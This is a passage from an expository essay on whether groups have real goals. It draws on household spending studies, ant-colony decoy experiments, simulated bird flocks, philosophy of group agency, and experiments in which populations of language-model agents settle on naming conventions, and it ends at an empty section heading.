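Other things changed in the 1970s, so the timing alone isn't conclusive. A later analysis, which used data on individual households and covered a much wider range of goods, also found that mothers and children gained at fathers' expense. It found no similar shift among married couples without children, whom the policy didn't affect. Another possibility is that people spend money called "child benefit" on children, whoever receives it. That could explain the change in spending on children's clothes, but hardly the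 change in spending on women's clothes.

In 1998, Martin Browning and Pierre-André Chiappori tested the one-agent theory in a different way, using Canadian surveys of household spending. Suppose a rational shopper is compensated for price rises, so that she is never worse off. Adding a penny to the price of tea should then change her coffee purchases by exactly as much as adding a penny to the price of coffee changes her tea purchases. Browning and Chiappori could not reject this symmetry for people living alone, but they did reject it for couples, along with income pooling.

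They then tried a less demanding theory, in which the two partners have separate utilities, U₁ and U₂, and reach an outcome that neither could improve on without hurting the other. Such a couple acts as if it maximised

μU₁ + (1 − μ)U₂

where μ, a number between 0 and 1, measures the first partner's influence. If μ were constant, this would be a single agent again. But a change in prices or in who receives the income can alter μ, and then the couple's goal changes as well. None of the predictions that Browning and Chiappori tested for this theory failed. A looser theory is harder to refute, so this is weaker support than it sounds. Still, it suggests that the one-agent description of a couple leaves out just one important variable, the balance of power between them.

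### A goal that neither partner has

If a couple passes the pooling test, does that mean they share a goal? Not necessarily. Suppose a husband earns 60 and a wife earns 40, and each decides separately how much to spend on the children. Each one's utility is

ln(own spending) + ln(total spent on the children)

Each partner gives to the children until the total spent on them equals what that partner has left. This happens when both partners keep 33.3 and the children also get 33.3, with the husband paying 26.7 and the wife 6.7. If we move 10 from the husband to the wife, he gives 10 less and she gives 10 more. Everyone's spending stays the same, so an economist would find perfect income pooling.

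The couple in fact behaves just like one agent with this utility:

ln(husband's spending) + ln(wife's spending) + ln(total spent on the children)

The household predictably pursues this goal, though neither partner has it. Each partner cares about the children as much as about their own spending, and not at all about the other's spending. The imaginary single agent cares about both partners' spending, but gives the children only a third of the weight. Both partners would be better off if they each kept 25 and the children got 50, but they don't reach this arrangement because each would be tempted to give less.

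The prediction fails once one partner stops contributing. If the husband earns 80 and the wife 20, she gives nothing, and he keeps 40 and gives the children 40. If 10 of his income then moves to her, she keeps all 30, while he keeps 35 and gives 35, so the children lose 5. A single agent with the same total income would have bought the same things as before. Someone who had studied only couples with fairly equal incomes would have had no reason to expect this.

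### Ants and the decoy

Ants of the genus *Temnothorax* live in small colonies and often have to choose a new home. Scouts look for possible nests, and those that find an acceptable one recruit others to it. If a colony ranks nests by quality, its choice between two of them shouldn't depend on which other nests are available. Many animals, including people, fail this test. When they choose between two options, A and B, adding a *decoy*, a third option that is similar to B but clearly worse, often makes B more popular than A.

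Edwards and Pratt (2009), in *Rationality in collective decision-making by ant colonies*, gave whole colonies this problem. As Scientific American's *Mindless Collectives Better at Rational Decision-Making Than Brainy Individuals* recounts, 26 colonies split roughly equally between two nests. The experimenters then added decoys, such as a nest that resembled B but was even brighter inside, which made it worse from the ants' point of view. The decoys had no detectable effect. (For 26 choices, an even split has a margin of error of about 19 percentage points either way, so a small effect could have escaped notice.)

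To test whether ants are immune to decoys, Sasaki and Pratt (2011), in *Emergence of group rationality from irrational individuals*, gave isolated ants and intact colonies the same choice between two nests. The isolated ants' preference changed depending on which decoy they had experienced, while the colonies' preferences stayed the same with or without a decoy. According to *Transients as the Basis for Information Flow in Complex Adaptive Systems*, the isolated ants came from the same colonies that chose consistently. So assuming a stable ranking of nests predicts a colony's choice better than it predicts the choice of one of its ants in isolation.

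Sasaki and Pratt point out that their colonies suppressed an error that the ants had in common. This differs from the familiar effect by which large groups average out their members' mistakes, because voting suppresses random errors but amplifies shared ones. Suppose 101 ants vote independently between two nests and each has a 55 percent chance of picking the better one. The majority will pick it about 84 percent of the time. But if the two nests are equally good and a decoy gives every ant a 55 percent chance of picking B, the majority will pick B about 84 percent of the time.

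A likely explanation is that most ants in a colony never make the comparison that would mislead them. *How collective comparisons emerge without individual comparisons of the options* describes a simple model in which each ant that visits a nest either accepts it and starts recruiting or rejects it and keeps searching. The model reproduces the colonies' choices even though its ants don't compare nests. Suppose 60 scouts find nest A, 60 find nest B, and half of each group accept, so that 30 ants recruit to each nest. If a decoy diverts some scouts and only 40 find each of the good nests, 20 will recruit to each. The decoy slows the colony down but doesn't favour either nest. In the experiments, colonies chose well between two nests even when no single ant could have compared them.

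The colony's advantage has limits. *Ant colonies outperform individuals when a sensory discrimination task is difficult* (Sasaki, Granovskiy and colleagues, 2013) found that colonies beat single ants at telling apart two nests of similar quality, but that single ants did better when the difference was obvious. *Collective Irrationality and Positive Feedback* says only that colonies are immune to irrational choices in some situations, and contrasts them with the slime mould *Physarum polycephalum*, whose preference between two foods changes when a third is added. Like a colony, the slime mould chooses without a central brain, so spreading a decision over a large body doesn't by itself make the decision consistent.

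A stable ranking of options also may not predict how long a group takes to choose. *Nest attributes influence choice accuracy, but not decision latency in acorn ants*, a 2026 study, reports that when two nests are similar, single ants take longer to move, while colonies take less time. Treating the colony as a large ant with better judgement would therefore predict its choice correctly but not its timing.

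In comparing colonies with isolated ants, *Parallel vs. comparative evaluation of alternative options by colonies and individuals* cautions that a worker rarely decides anything away from her colony, and that evolution hasn't shaped her to do well alone. Testing her in isolation leaves out what she would normally learn from other ants. Individual ants also favour good nests over bad ones, but the colony does so more consistently.

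### What a simulated flock knows

Flocks of birds are a favourite example of a group that moves as if it had one mind. In *What the flock knows that the birds do not*, Maisto, Nuzzi and Pezzulo (2025) simulated a flock to see whether it could count as an agent and know things that its members don't. They put 100 birds on a ten-by-ten grid, one to a cell, each heading in one of four directions. The birds followed *active inference*, a theory in which an agent adjusts its beliefs and actions to reduce the mismatch between its model of the world and what it senses. Each bird observed its eight neighbours and inferred which way to head, and over time their headings aligned.

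To decide which birds belonged to the flock, Maisto and colleagues looked for a *Markov blanket*, a boundary between the inside and outside of a system. Once you know the blanket's state, learning about the outside tells you nothing more about the inside. In practice, they drew a network that linked birds by how often they headed the same way over a few time steps, then found the line along which it divided most easily. The birds nearest the line, typically the closest 10 to 20 percent, made up the blanket. The rest were inside or outside the flock, depending on which side of the line they fell.

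This shows less than it seems to because the cutoff is a percentage, so the procedure will label some birds as a blanket in almost any network, whether or not they screen anything off. A more convincing test would have checked directly whether the outside birds helped predict the inside ones once the blanket was known.

Maisto and colleagues then added a predator that appeared at a random place for one step, first at step 5, when the birds were still disorganised, and again at step 35, when they had formed a large flock. Birds that sensed it entered a state of "stress" and fled in random directions, and their stress spread to their neighbours. Across 468 runs, after excluding 32 in which the first panic hadn't died down in time, alignment fell sooner after the predator's second appearance than after its first, although stress spread in the same way both times. Maisto and colleagues suggest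 that information may have travelled more efficiently through the larger flock.

A more mundane explanation is that birds that are already disorganised have little alignment to lose. With four possible directions, two random headings match a quarter of the time. Suppose a fifth of the birds, scattered over the grid, turn at random. If 90 percent of neighbouring pairs matched beforehand, about 67 percent will match afterwards; if only 30 percent matched, about 28 percent will. At step 5, the rest of the birds lining up could easily hide this small second loss.

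The main result concerns *synergy*, the information that two things give only when taken together. Suppose two birds each face north or south at random, but always face the same way when the predator is in the east and opposite ways when it is in the west. Someone who sees one bird learns nothing about the predator, while someone who sees both knows where it is. With the formulas that Maisto and colleagues use, the synergy of a pair is

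S = I(both birds; predator) − the larger of I(bird 1; predator) and I(bird 2; predator)

where I is the information, in bits, that the birds' headings give about which quarter of the grid the predator appeared in. They computed it for all 4,950 pairs of birds over 1,000 runs. To rule out chance, they compared the results with 500 sets in which they had shuffled the predator's positions.

A single bird's heading gave no detectable information about either predator. Pairs of headings gave some information about the second predator but, on average, none about the first. Adjacent birds showed synergy for both predators, birds three or five cells apart showed it only for the second, and birds seven cells apart showed it for neither. Maisto and colleagues conclude that the flock as a whole has implicit knowledge of where the predator was, and that this knowledge reaches further when the flock is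 larger.

But the calculation used only the birds' headings, not their stress or positions, and a stressed bird's position is a good clue to where the predator is. The birds fled at random, so it isn't surprising that one bird's heading is uninformative. It is also unclear who has the information in the pairs of birds. A scientist with records of 1,000 runs can extract it, but nothing in the simulation compares two distant birds and acts on the result. In the Bank of New England case, the court at least expected the bank to use what its tellers collectively knew.

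It is hard to tell from the simulation whether the flock has a goal. The flock broke up in response to danger, and Maisto and colleagues didn't measure whether this helped any bird escape. They do report that the flock kept its overall direction and rough shape while its boundary shifted, which is a promising start for a macro variable. One could easily test this directly by predicting the flock's direction ten steps ahead from its present direction, then measuring how much adding the individual headings improves the forecast. Even if they didn't improve it at all, the flock would still be much like the hurricane. Every bird follows the same fixed rules, so the theorem about members who never adapt would count against any group-level agent that kept track of everything the birds sensed.

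### Changing what the description ignores

The most revealing trials changed something that the group-level description treats as irrelevant, so the description fails if the group responds. Moving £100 between Anna and Ben does not change their total income, and moving an allowance from husbands to wives does not change the family's income. Adding a decoy nest does not change the quality of the two good nests.

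Whether a group's members are rational is a poor guide to whether the group behaves consistently. Carla and Dev were each consistent but their joint purchases weren't, while random shoppers and easily misled ants formed consistent groups. How the members' responses combine matters more. In a Gorman economy, a transfer has no net effect because the gainer and the loser respond equally and in opposite directions. The two parents who gave separately also offset a transfer, because each adjusted to what the other gave. In the ant colony, the recruiting system keeps most ants from making the comparison that would mislead them. For the British couples, nothing seems to have fully offset the change in who held the money.

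The kitchen-scale analyst could look for a similar change. Suppose the company moves responsibility for hospital tenders from the sales manager to someone with different targets and contacts, and changes nothing else. If the company keeps bidding as before, she has some evidence that the goal she ascribes to it is not just the sales manager's habit.

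## Does successful prediction make a group's goal real?

Suppose the kitchen-scale company passes every check so far. It keeps bidding for hospital tenders after a new manager takes them over, it applies for a place in the national catalogue, and reading the managers' diaries doesn't improve the analyst's forecasts. A critic can still object to the test itself, by denying that these checks are good evidence or that many real groups would pass them. Or she can accept the results but deny that passing the test means the company has a real goal.

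### Too many agents

List and Pettit's book *Group Agency* (2011) draws on Dennett's intentional stance but reserves agency for certain groups. A group must have states that represent the world, states that motivate it and the ability to act on both, and it must be at least modestly rational. "Mere collections" of people don't qualify. The philosopher Marc Champagne thinks List and Pettit can't have it both ways. In a review of the book, Champagne (2014) argues roughly as follows:

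1. Treating groups as agents is justified because it yields good predictions.
2. If we want to say that these predictions describe something real, Dennett's account of patterns is the promising way to do it.
3. On that account all patterns are equally real, whether or not an organised group produces them.
4. So List and Pettit have no grounds for saying that only organised groups are real.

One of Champagne's examples is the phrase "what generation X values", which List and Pettit themselves cite as ordinary talk about groups. Generation X holds no meetings and has no procedure for reaching decisions, so it doesn't meet their definition. They would presumably have to call such talk an error, even though advertisers may well make money from it. Champagne suspects that they chose their definition to include commercial corporations and exclude ethnic groups.

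We can accept that all patterns are equally real and still deny that generation X is an agent. A hurricane's path is a real pattern but not a goal. Generation X's values may be a real pattern too, probably what List would call an aggregate attitude. To tell whether generation X also has goals, we need further checks, such as whether it would act differently if its actions had different effects. A group doesn't need a constitution or a board to pass these checks, so an ant colony might pass and a badly run committee might fail. This comes close to Champagne's view that List and Pettit may prefer to study corporations but shouldn't turn that preference into "a momentous threshold".

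Champagne also objects that List and Pettit allow people to contribute to a group agent without knowing that it exists, which he says would make such claims nearly impossible to falsify. None of the kitchen-scale company's managers knows about the hospital goal, but the analyst's claim is still easy to falsify. If the company ignores the next few hospital tenders, she is wrong. The managers' ignorance only means that she can't check her claim by asking them.

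Champagne also points out that a crude theory can predict better than a sophisticated one, in which case List and Pettit's careful definitions are wasted effort. This is a good reason to compare the predictions from every goal with those of a simple baseline, as with the shoppers who choose at random. These points don't count against the prediction test itself. Champagne accepts prediction as the standard, but objects to people who infer reality from successful prediction only for the groups they like.

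### The party that denies the science

Lars Moen, a political philosopher, also accepts the standard but thinks groups often fail to meet it. *Redundant Group Agency* (Moen 2019) starts from the rule that something is an agent if and only if we can explain and predict its behaviour better by treating it as one. Someone who takes the intentional stance expects an agent to believe what the evidence plainly supports. But a group's official beliefs often come from votes, and members can have good reasons to vote dishonestly.

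In his example, a political party has to judge three propositions:

- p: greenhouse-gas emissions cause global warming.
- p → q: if they do, the party should support policies to reduce them.
- q: the party should support such policies.

The party votes on the first two and derives its answer to the third. All three members privately believe p, for which the evidence is overwhelming. But two of them don't want the party to support the policies, and they care more about that than about stating the science correctly, so they vote against p.

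| | p | p → q | q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Member B | Believes yes, votes no | No | No |
| Member C | Believes yes, votes no | No | No |
| Party | No | No | No |

An outsider who treats the party as a rational agent wrongly expects it to accept p. Someone who knows what B and C want could have predicted the party's answer. In Moen's view, we should then stop treating the party as an agent and look at its members instead.

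B and C have no need to lie, which weakens the example. If everyone votes honestly, the party accepts p by three votes to none and rejects p → q by two to one, so it has no reason to support the policies. As long as every member accepts p, the majority on the second question will also decide the third. Moen suggests that a lie might still be worthwhile as insurance, in case other members change their minds or have lied about their own intentions. This could work if the party voted on p in spring and on p → q in autumn. If C changed his mind over the summer, B would benefit from the party's earlier denial of p.

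Lying helps List and Pettit's three worker-owners much more directly. If they vote honestly on the premises, they will give up a pay rise for a safety guard that none of them thinks is worth it. The worker who doubts that the danger is serious can prevent this by pretending to doubt the guard's effectiveness too. The company then rejects the sacrifice, and everyone is happy with the result. But the company now officially believes that the guard wouldn't work, although two of its three owners think it would. Someone who had read favourable test reports on the guard and expected the company to believe them would have predicted wrongly.

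List and Pettit anticipated this kind of problem and proposed designing groups so that honesty is *incentive compatible*, meaning that no member can get a group judgment she likes better by misstating her own. They show that this holds if the group's answer to each question depends only on the votes on that question, and extra votes in favour never turn a yes into a no. Voting on premises meets these conditions for the premises but not for the conclusion, which depends on votes about other things. So members who care only about getting the premises right can safely be honest, while members who care about the conclusion may gain by lying.

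List and Pettit therefore suggest changing what members care about, for example by building a culture in which people win esteem for honest judgment. They admit that it is hard to see how to do this. Moen replies that they promised an account that would work for "real people, who behave strategically when this is expedient", and that an account of well-behaved people does not fulfill that promise.

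A better reply draws on Moen's own example of Linda, an imagined woman who denies that emissions cause global warming because she wants to go on consuming as much as she does. Moen still counts Linda as an agent, because there are no smaller agents inside her trying to control what she believes. But on the rule he started from, what happens inside her shouldn't matter. We can predict Linda by assuming she believes what suits her, and the same assumption works for the party. It opposes climate policy, so we can expect it to cast doubt on climate science. People who follow politics often make such forecasts without knowing how anyone voted in a committee. Dennett's method allows for such departures from perfect rationality. Champagne questions whether false beliefs are always a malfunction. He thinks some religious groups owe their cohesion to their disregard for evidence.

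Still, Moen may be right about many groups. In effect he predicts that a forecaster who knows the members' private aims will often predict the group's behavior better than one who knows only the group's record. He claims only that groups have a source of error that individuals lack, not that the intentional stance never works for them. How much this matters will vary between groups, and Moen's cases are hypothetical, so they don't show how common the problem is. His argument gives us a reason to expect fewer groups to pass the prediction test, but it doesn't discredit the test.

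### Restating the company as people

Kirk Ludwig, a philosopher of collective action, has an objection that would apply even to a group that passed the prediction test perfectly. In *Do corporations have minds of their own?* (2017), he starts by observing that people come and go while a corporation's structure of roles remains. This encourages us to say that the corporation has beliefs and goals distinct from those of the people in the roles. Ludwig gives a deflationary account of such talk, in which it commits us to much less than it seems to.

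Ludwig's account uses the idea of a *status function*, a function that something has because people collectively accept that it has it. People can buy bread with a metal disc, for example, because they accept it as a coin. Institutional roles, according to Ludwig, have a special kind of status function, which the person in the role carries out partly by acting intentionally in it. A judge, unlike a coin, has to act intentionally to perform the function. We can therefore explain how a court convicted a bank in terms of the people who hold certain roles, what they intentionally did in them, and what everyone else accepts about those roles. If we can do this for everything we say about a corporation's intentions, we don't need to suppose that it also has a mind.

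But restating a pattern in terms of its parts doesn't make it any less real. We can restate any claim about a glider, for example, as a longer claim about cells. Someone who described the kitchen-scale company only in terms of its employees could also miss that a hospital would treat a bid as the same bid whichever employee submitted it. Nozick's Martians missed the same kind of fact about the stockbroker.

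Ludwig's account suits decisions that somebody has the authority to make, such as a verdict. It is harder to apply to the company's hospital goal, because nobody adopted that goal, in a role or otherwise. Ludwig could reply that the company therefore has no such intention and that the analyst is speaking figuratively. The analyst could agree without changing any of her forecasts, because he objects only to inferring a corporate mind from successful prediction.

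### Are a firm's beliefs the same kind of thing as a person's?

The philosopher Robert Rupert (2019) asks a narrower question in *Group Minds and Natural Kinds*. He defines realism about group minds as the view that groups have cognitive states of the same *natural kind* as those of individual people. A natural kind is a category that exists in nature and that scientists try to identify. One word can cover more than one natural kind, as "jade" refers to two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite.

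Rupert uses this point against an argument of List's. List argues that we should provisionally accept the existence of whatever our best scientific theories refer to, and that we should therefore provisionally accept that firms have beliefs and desires, since our best theories of how firms behave in markets attribute these to them. Rupert replies that economists and psychologists may still not be referring to the same thing when they use the word "belief". Firms don't do some of the things people do, such as putting children down for naps or learning the alphabet from a song. It would hardly be surprising if the states that guide a person's life were of a different kind from the ones that produce a court's decisions.

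He proposes to settle such questions by looking at how scientists extend their models. Physicists begin with a simple equation for an idealised pendulum. They add a term for friction and another for an outside force, and the resulting family of equations describes many different systems. This is good evidence that all these systems are harmonic oscillators. We would have similar evidence for group beliefs if our best models of human belief fit firms after small changes, and the part that stayed the same helped to explain both people and firms.

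Rupert doubts that this will happen. List and Pettit are functionalists, who hold that a mental state is defined by the role it plays in a whole system of states. In a person, that system includes perception, hope, fear, memory and dreaming. A firm that sets its prices rationally matches only a small part of that system.

He does look for something that minds and groups might share. He suggests that a cognitive system is a lasting set of mechanisms that work together, in overlapping combinations, to produce many kinds of intelligent behaviour. When a woman walks around a chair, for example, the mechanisms in her brain that detect edges and judge distance work with others that control her legs. Many groups might meet a slightly modified version of this condition, but so might chemical and biological systems that have nothing to do with thinking.

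Groups also tend to do only one thing. The US Supreme Court issues decisions and a basketball team plays basketball, but neither does much else as a group. A person is more flexible than any specialised part of her brain, whereas a group is nearly always less flexible than the people in it. (This seems fairer to basketball teams than to large firms, which design products, borrow money, sue each other and lobby governments.)

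Rupert's other main argument is about economy. All the judges on an appeal court might vote to uphold a conviction although none of them believes the defendant is guilty. One might be following precedent and another might fear a riot. Their reasons fully explain the decision, so we don't need to suppose that the court itself believes the defendant is guilty. Defenders of group minds often reply that, by the same reasoning, we would have to stop explaining what people do by their beliefs and refer only to their brain cells. Rupert thinks the comparison fails because beliefs and brain cells belong to different domains, which is why we can ask whether one reduces to the other. Group beliefs and individual beliefs are supposed to be the same sort of thing, so we only have to decide how many of them we need.

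But useful macro variables are often the same sort of thing as the micro variables they summarise. The Earth has a position, and so does each of its atoms. The Earth's position is nothing over and above the positions of its atoms, and astronomers can use it to predict the orbit, so they don't consider it an unnecessary extra. Similarly, if a court's policy is a pattern in what its judges do, it isn't a further belief on top of theirs. The pattern also looks useless in Rupert's example because the example involves a single decision whose causes we already know. A court's policy would be more useful to a lawyer who had to predict the court's decisions over thirty years, as judges retired and their successors followed precedent.

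Rupert has a good answer to List and Pettit's further claim that we have little chance of persuading or pressuring a group if we think only about its members. List and Pettit's own designs specify which members vote on which question, so anyone who wants to change the result knows whom to talk to. Rupert points out that the American lobbying industry depends on this. Lobbyists need details about a group's members because they are paid to change its decisions. A competitor who only needs to know what a firm will do next quarter can often ignore those details.

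His question about natural kinds remains open. A company's goal might be real but differ from a person's desire as much as jadeite differs from nephrite. The prediction test wouldn't reveal this, because it doesn't compare companies with people. So anyone who wants to infer from the test that a company has a mind needs a separate argument.

### Evidence from dealing with a group

In *How to Tell If a Group Is an Agent*, Pettit (2014) accepts that group agents exist but thinks forecasts are the wrong kind of evidence for them. We can learn about an individual both from her behaviour in general and by interacting with her as one person with another. For groups, he argues, only evidence of interpersonal interaction, direct or indirect, can establish agency in practice. The groups we recognise as agents can all make contracts and commitments.

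To see the appeal of this view, we can imagine a hospital that buys scales from our company. Anyone who merely watches the company will see hundreds of employees acting on their own aims, and those aims might explain everything it does. But the hospital can ask the company to guarantee spare parts for ten years and, if it agrees, later hold it to that guarantee. By then, the manager who signed it may have left and the parts may have become expensive to make, but her successors still have to treat the promise as theirs. If they keep this promise and others like it, the hospital has learned something about the company that it couldn't have learned from any one employee.

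Pettit also uses this capacity to answer the charge that group agents are fictions, or fronts for the individuals behind them. Some companies are fronts, such as a fraudster's shell company, which pursues whatever goals he has and breaks its promises whenever he does. But people who want to create a group rational enough to be an agent have to give it an identity and an integrity of its own. Because of the discursive dilemma, such a group must sometimes stand by commitments that most of its current members would reject.

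The kitchen-scale company makes contracts, so it is an agent by Pettit's standard. The standard gives less support to the claim that the company has a hospital goal, because a spokesman asked what the company wanted would probably talk about kitchens. An ant colony couldn't qualify as an agent, since nobody can make a contract with one.

Unlike most of the other objections, this one targets the test itself. Pettit is right that a record of correct forecasts is weak evidence, but interaction isn't the only way to supplement it. Sasaki and Pratt tested their ant colonies by adding decoy nests, and the British government unintentionally tested couples by moving an allowance from husbands to wives. Neither test involved talking with a group. Such tests can also reveal more than a group's own statements, since companies publish mission statements for many reasons. The ability to make commitments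 seems important for deciding which groups we can hold to account, but it seems too strict a condition for having any goal at all.

### Two goals for one record

More than one goal may fit whatever evidence we use, but some differences between goals are unimportant. For example, doubling a utility function doesn't change which actions are best in any situation. The philosopher Donald Davidson compared rival interpretations of a person to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which express the same temperatures in different numbers.

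In *Real Patterns*, Dennett accepts that two people might attribute substantially different beliefs to the same person, and even make different predictions about her, with no further fact to settle which of them was right. They would disagree about which parts of her behaviour belonged to the pattern and which were noise. Both patterns would be real, and each observer would choose between them on practical grounds, such as which errors he could best tolerate.

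For example, suppose a second analyst thinks that the kitchen-scale company wants long contracts. Since hospitals usually sign long contracts, she mostly makes the same forecasts as the first analyst. Out of 100 yes-or-no decisions by the company, the analysts agree on 80 and are right on 75 of those. They disagree on the other 20, and each is right on 10. Each has therefore made 85 correct forecasts.

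It may still be possible to decide between the two goals. Someone who hears both forecasts can be 94 percent confident when they agree, but when they disagree, each is equally likely to be right. If yes and no are equally common and equally easy to predict, she has about 0.61 bits of uncertainty per decision after hearing one forecast and 0.47 after hearing both. Each analyst has therefore missed something the other noticed, and by the prediction test neither goal completely describes the company. Perhaps the company wants both hospitals and long contracts, or wants steady income and gets it from both. An experiment in which a chain of schools offered the company a long contract would also help, because the two analysts would make opposite forecasts.

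Dennett's claim is about disagreements that would survive all such efforts. These are possible, and they are more likely for groups than for people because groups usually provide less behaviour to interpret. They would show that we can't always speak of *the* goal of a group, but not that its behaviour lacks a pattern, since both observers would still predict it better than chance.

Two recent papers about artificial agents go further. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that we can only measure a system's agency relative to a frame of reference. They consider four properties that philosophers have thought essential to agency: an agent has a boundary that separates it from its surroundings, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts. They argue that whether a system has any one of these depends on choices we make in describing it. As we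 saw, whether the kitchen-scale company adapts to a new catalogue may depend on whether we count hiring as something it does.

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) focus on the observer rather than the frame. They examine attempts to detect goals from a system's behaviour and from its internal states, find technical and conceptual problems with both, and conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Dennett is a precedent for this view. As Moen notes, he wrote in 1971 that a thing is an agent only in relation to the strategies of someone trying to predict it.

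A description can depend on a frame without being arbitrary. A train passenger is at rest relative to her seat and moving at 200 kilometres an hour relative to the track, and both descriptions are facts. Similarly, an analyst who says in advance which variables, time scale and possible goals she is considering can be proved wrong. Her choice of frame also doesn't guarantee that she will find anything. An observer of the three members who follow the majority can sort their micro states however she likes, but the members' behaviour determines which sorting passes the prediction test and gives useful forecasts.

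The comparison with motion is limited because nobody has exact rules for converting goals from one frame to another. Physicists have such rules for speeds, so two observers who disagree about a speed can show that they are describing the same motion. Two analysts who use different frames to identify a group's goals may be unable to reconcile their results. Frame-dependence makes a test result incomplete unless its frame is stated, and it rules out the claim that a group has a goal independently of any frame. People who claimed only that goals are real patterns can accept both points.

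### What is left for the goal to do

Even if everyone agrees on a company's goal, it may seem to have no work to do. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim developed the best-known version of this problem, called *causal exclusion*, about minds and brains. Applied to a group, it goes like this:

1. The states of the company's members (including its contracts, stock and software) are enough to bring about its next bid.
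2. The company's goal is not identical to those exact states, because it could have had the same goal with its members in different states.
3. If something is enough to bring about an event, nothing separate from it is also a cause, except in rare coincidences, as when two bullets hit a victim at once.
4. Therefore, the company's goal doesn't cause the bid.

One reply depends on what we mean by a cause. According to the philosopher James Woodward, one thing causes another, roughly, if intervening on the first would change the second. List and the philosopher Peter Menzies used a related idea to argue that a higher-level state can sometimes be the cause of an event when the detailed state underlying it isn't. We can see how this works by intervening on our three-member group, which starts in state 110, where members 1 and 2 hold 1 and member 3 holds 0. The table shows the chance that the next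 majority will hold 1.

| State | What we have changed | Majority rule | Leader rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | Nothing | 0.972 | 0.972 |
| 011 | Who holds what, but not the majority | 0.972 | 0.028 |
| 100 | The majority, but not member 1's view | 0.028 | 0.972 |

Under the majority rule, changing which members hold which view makes no difference as long as the majority stays the same, while changing the majority makes a large difference. State 110 was enough to produce the original chance of 0.972, but that chance depended on the majority rather than on the exact state. Under the leader rule, the results are reversed, and member 1's view is the cause. The third premise of the exclusion argument therefore fails on this understanding of causes. We also can't say in general whether groups' goals cause anything, because the answer differs from group to group.

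Rupert argues that replies to causal exclusion can't be used to defend group minds. Philosophers designed them for relations between different families of properties, such as mental and physical ones, whereas a group's beliefs and its members' beliefs would belong to the same family. But we can also compare interventions on properties of the same family. An economist can ask whether a town's food spending depends on its total income or on Anna's income in particular, although both are sums of money.

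A harder problem is that nobody can change a group's goal without changing something about its members, so an experiment can never isolate the goal. Medical researchers have a similar problem with total cholesterol. It is largely the sum of a harmful kind and a harmless kind, so the effect of a rise on a patient's heart depends on which kind rose. The effect of changing a group's goal could likewise depend on how it was changed. We can check by changing the goal in different ways. The kitchen-scale company might lose its interest in hospitals because of a new bonus scheme, because supermarkets started paying more, or because the hospital specialists retired. We can say its bids depended on the goal if they stop in the same way each time, but on one particular manager if they stop only when she leaves.

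Causal exclusion doesn't threaten the prediction test, since a variable can predict well without causing anything. Sailors rely on a falling barometer to warn them of storms, though forcing the needle down wouldn't cause a storm. The analyst works for a rival firm and has never been able to change the company's goals, so the hospital goal may so far have served her only as a predictor.

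## Experiments on groups of AI agents and mixed groups

Researchers can change the goals of a group of AI agents, restart the group from the same point and find out what each agent would do in ten thousand situations. The analyst can't do any of this with the kitchen-scale company. In most of these experiments, an agent is a copy of a language model, a program trained on a vast amount of text to continue a piece of writing. A researcher describes a situation to the model and treats its reply as the agent's decision. She can repeat the description thousands of times to find out how often the model makes each choice. Unlike with companies, we have something close to a full micro description of these groups, so we can check what a group-level description adds to it.

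### A preference that no agent starts with

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had groups of 24 agents play a naming game. At each step, the experimenters' program picked two agents at random, and each chose a letter from a list without seeing the other's choice. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent saw a record of its last five encounters, but nobody told it that it belonged to a larger group.

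When agents had ten letters to choose from, every agent in a group came to use the same letter, in groups built from each of four models. Groups settled on some letters much more often than others. To find the cause, the researchers used a simpler game with only two letters, Q and M. Before its first encounter, an agent based on Llama 3.1 had no detectable preference, choosing M in 50.8 percent of 10,000 trials, but groups of these agents favoured M.

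The imbalance appears by an agent's third choice. An agent that has failed to match twice, first playing M against Q and then Q against M, goes back to M 85 percent of the time. An agent with the mirror-image history, Q against M and then M against Q, goes back to Q only 45 percent of the time. If the agents treated the two letters alike, these figures would be equal. Each agent is therefore biased in how it responds to its history, even though it has no preference before it has one. Testing only fresh agents would miss this bias.

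A follow-up, *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025), measured those responses for every possible memory. The researchers then replaced the language model with random draws that had the same probabilities, which let them simulate much larger groups. They tested four models and eleven word pairs. In groups of 24, interaction could strengthen a preference that single agents had, create one where they had none, or reverse it. For example, single agents from all four models had nearly the same preference between "her" and "his", yet groups based on two of the models settled on "her" and groups based on the other two on "his".

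Chance matters less as the group grows. For one model and one pair of words, the share of groups that settled on the favoured word rose from 63 percent to 100 percent over four increasing group sizes. Above a certain size, which ranged from two agents to about 10,000, the outcome was always the same, and Flint and colleagues could calculate it with a *mean-field theory*. This theory tracks only the share of agents that have each possible memory. Which agent has which memory doesn't matter, because the agents are identical and meet at random.

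These groups therefore have a real group-level regularity. Before a group settles on a word, which word will win depends on memories spread across the whole population. After it settles, any one agent's choice reveals the convention, as with List's common attitudes.

The experiments don't show a group-level goal. The best evidence for one comes from attempts to overturn a settled convention. Flint Ashery and colleagues added agents that always used the letter the group had not settled on. The share needed to convert the rest was 2 percent of the group in one case and 67 percent in another. Llama 3.1 groups that started with everyone using Q switched to M without any added agents. Reaching M from either starting point doesn't establish that a group has M as a goal, since a ball also rolls to the bottom of a bowl from either side. The experimenters didn't test whether the group would find another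 route to M if the usual one were blocked. Each agent was told to score points, and a group that agreed on Q would have scored just as many.

### Did the agents already know the answer?

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, object that descriptions of such games were probably in the models' training data. They described the game to 14 models, ten times each, and asked what it resembled, what to do after a match and how the game would end. Most models' answers identified a coordination game and recommended repeating a successful choice. Many also predicted that play would converge. The agents may therefore be reproducing published results instead of discovering a convention.

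In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli point out that the models assumed the game had only two players. In a larger group, agents that always stuck to their first successful letter could hinder a common convention, because different pairs would have settled on different letters. An agent also can't predict which letter will win just from knowing that such games converge, and that knowledge doesn't explain why a few stubborn agents can overturn the result.

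The reply is convincing about the choice of letter, but it leaves a large role for shared training. All the agents in a group are copies of one model, so they respond to their histories in the same lopsided way. Anyone who measures that response can predict the group's preference without ascribing a goal to it. Whether a regularity began in the training data doesn't affect the prediction test, but it matters a great deal to anyone who wants to use these groups as stand-ins for human societies.

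### What a forecaster has to know about each agent

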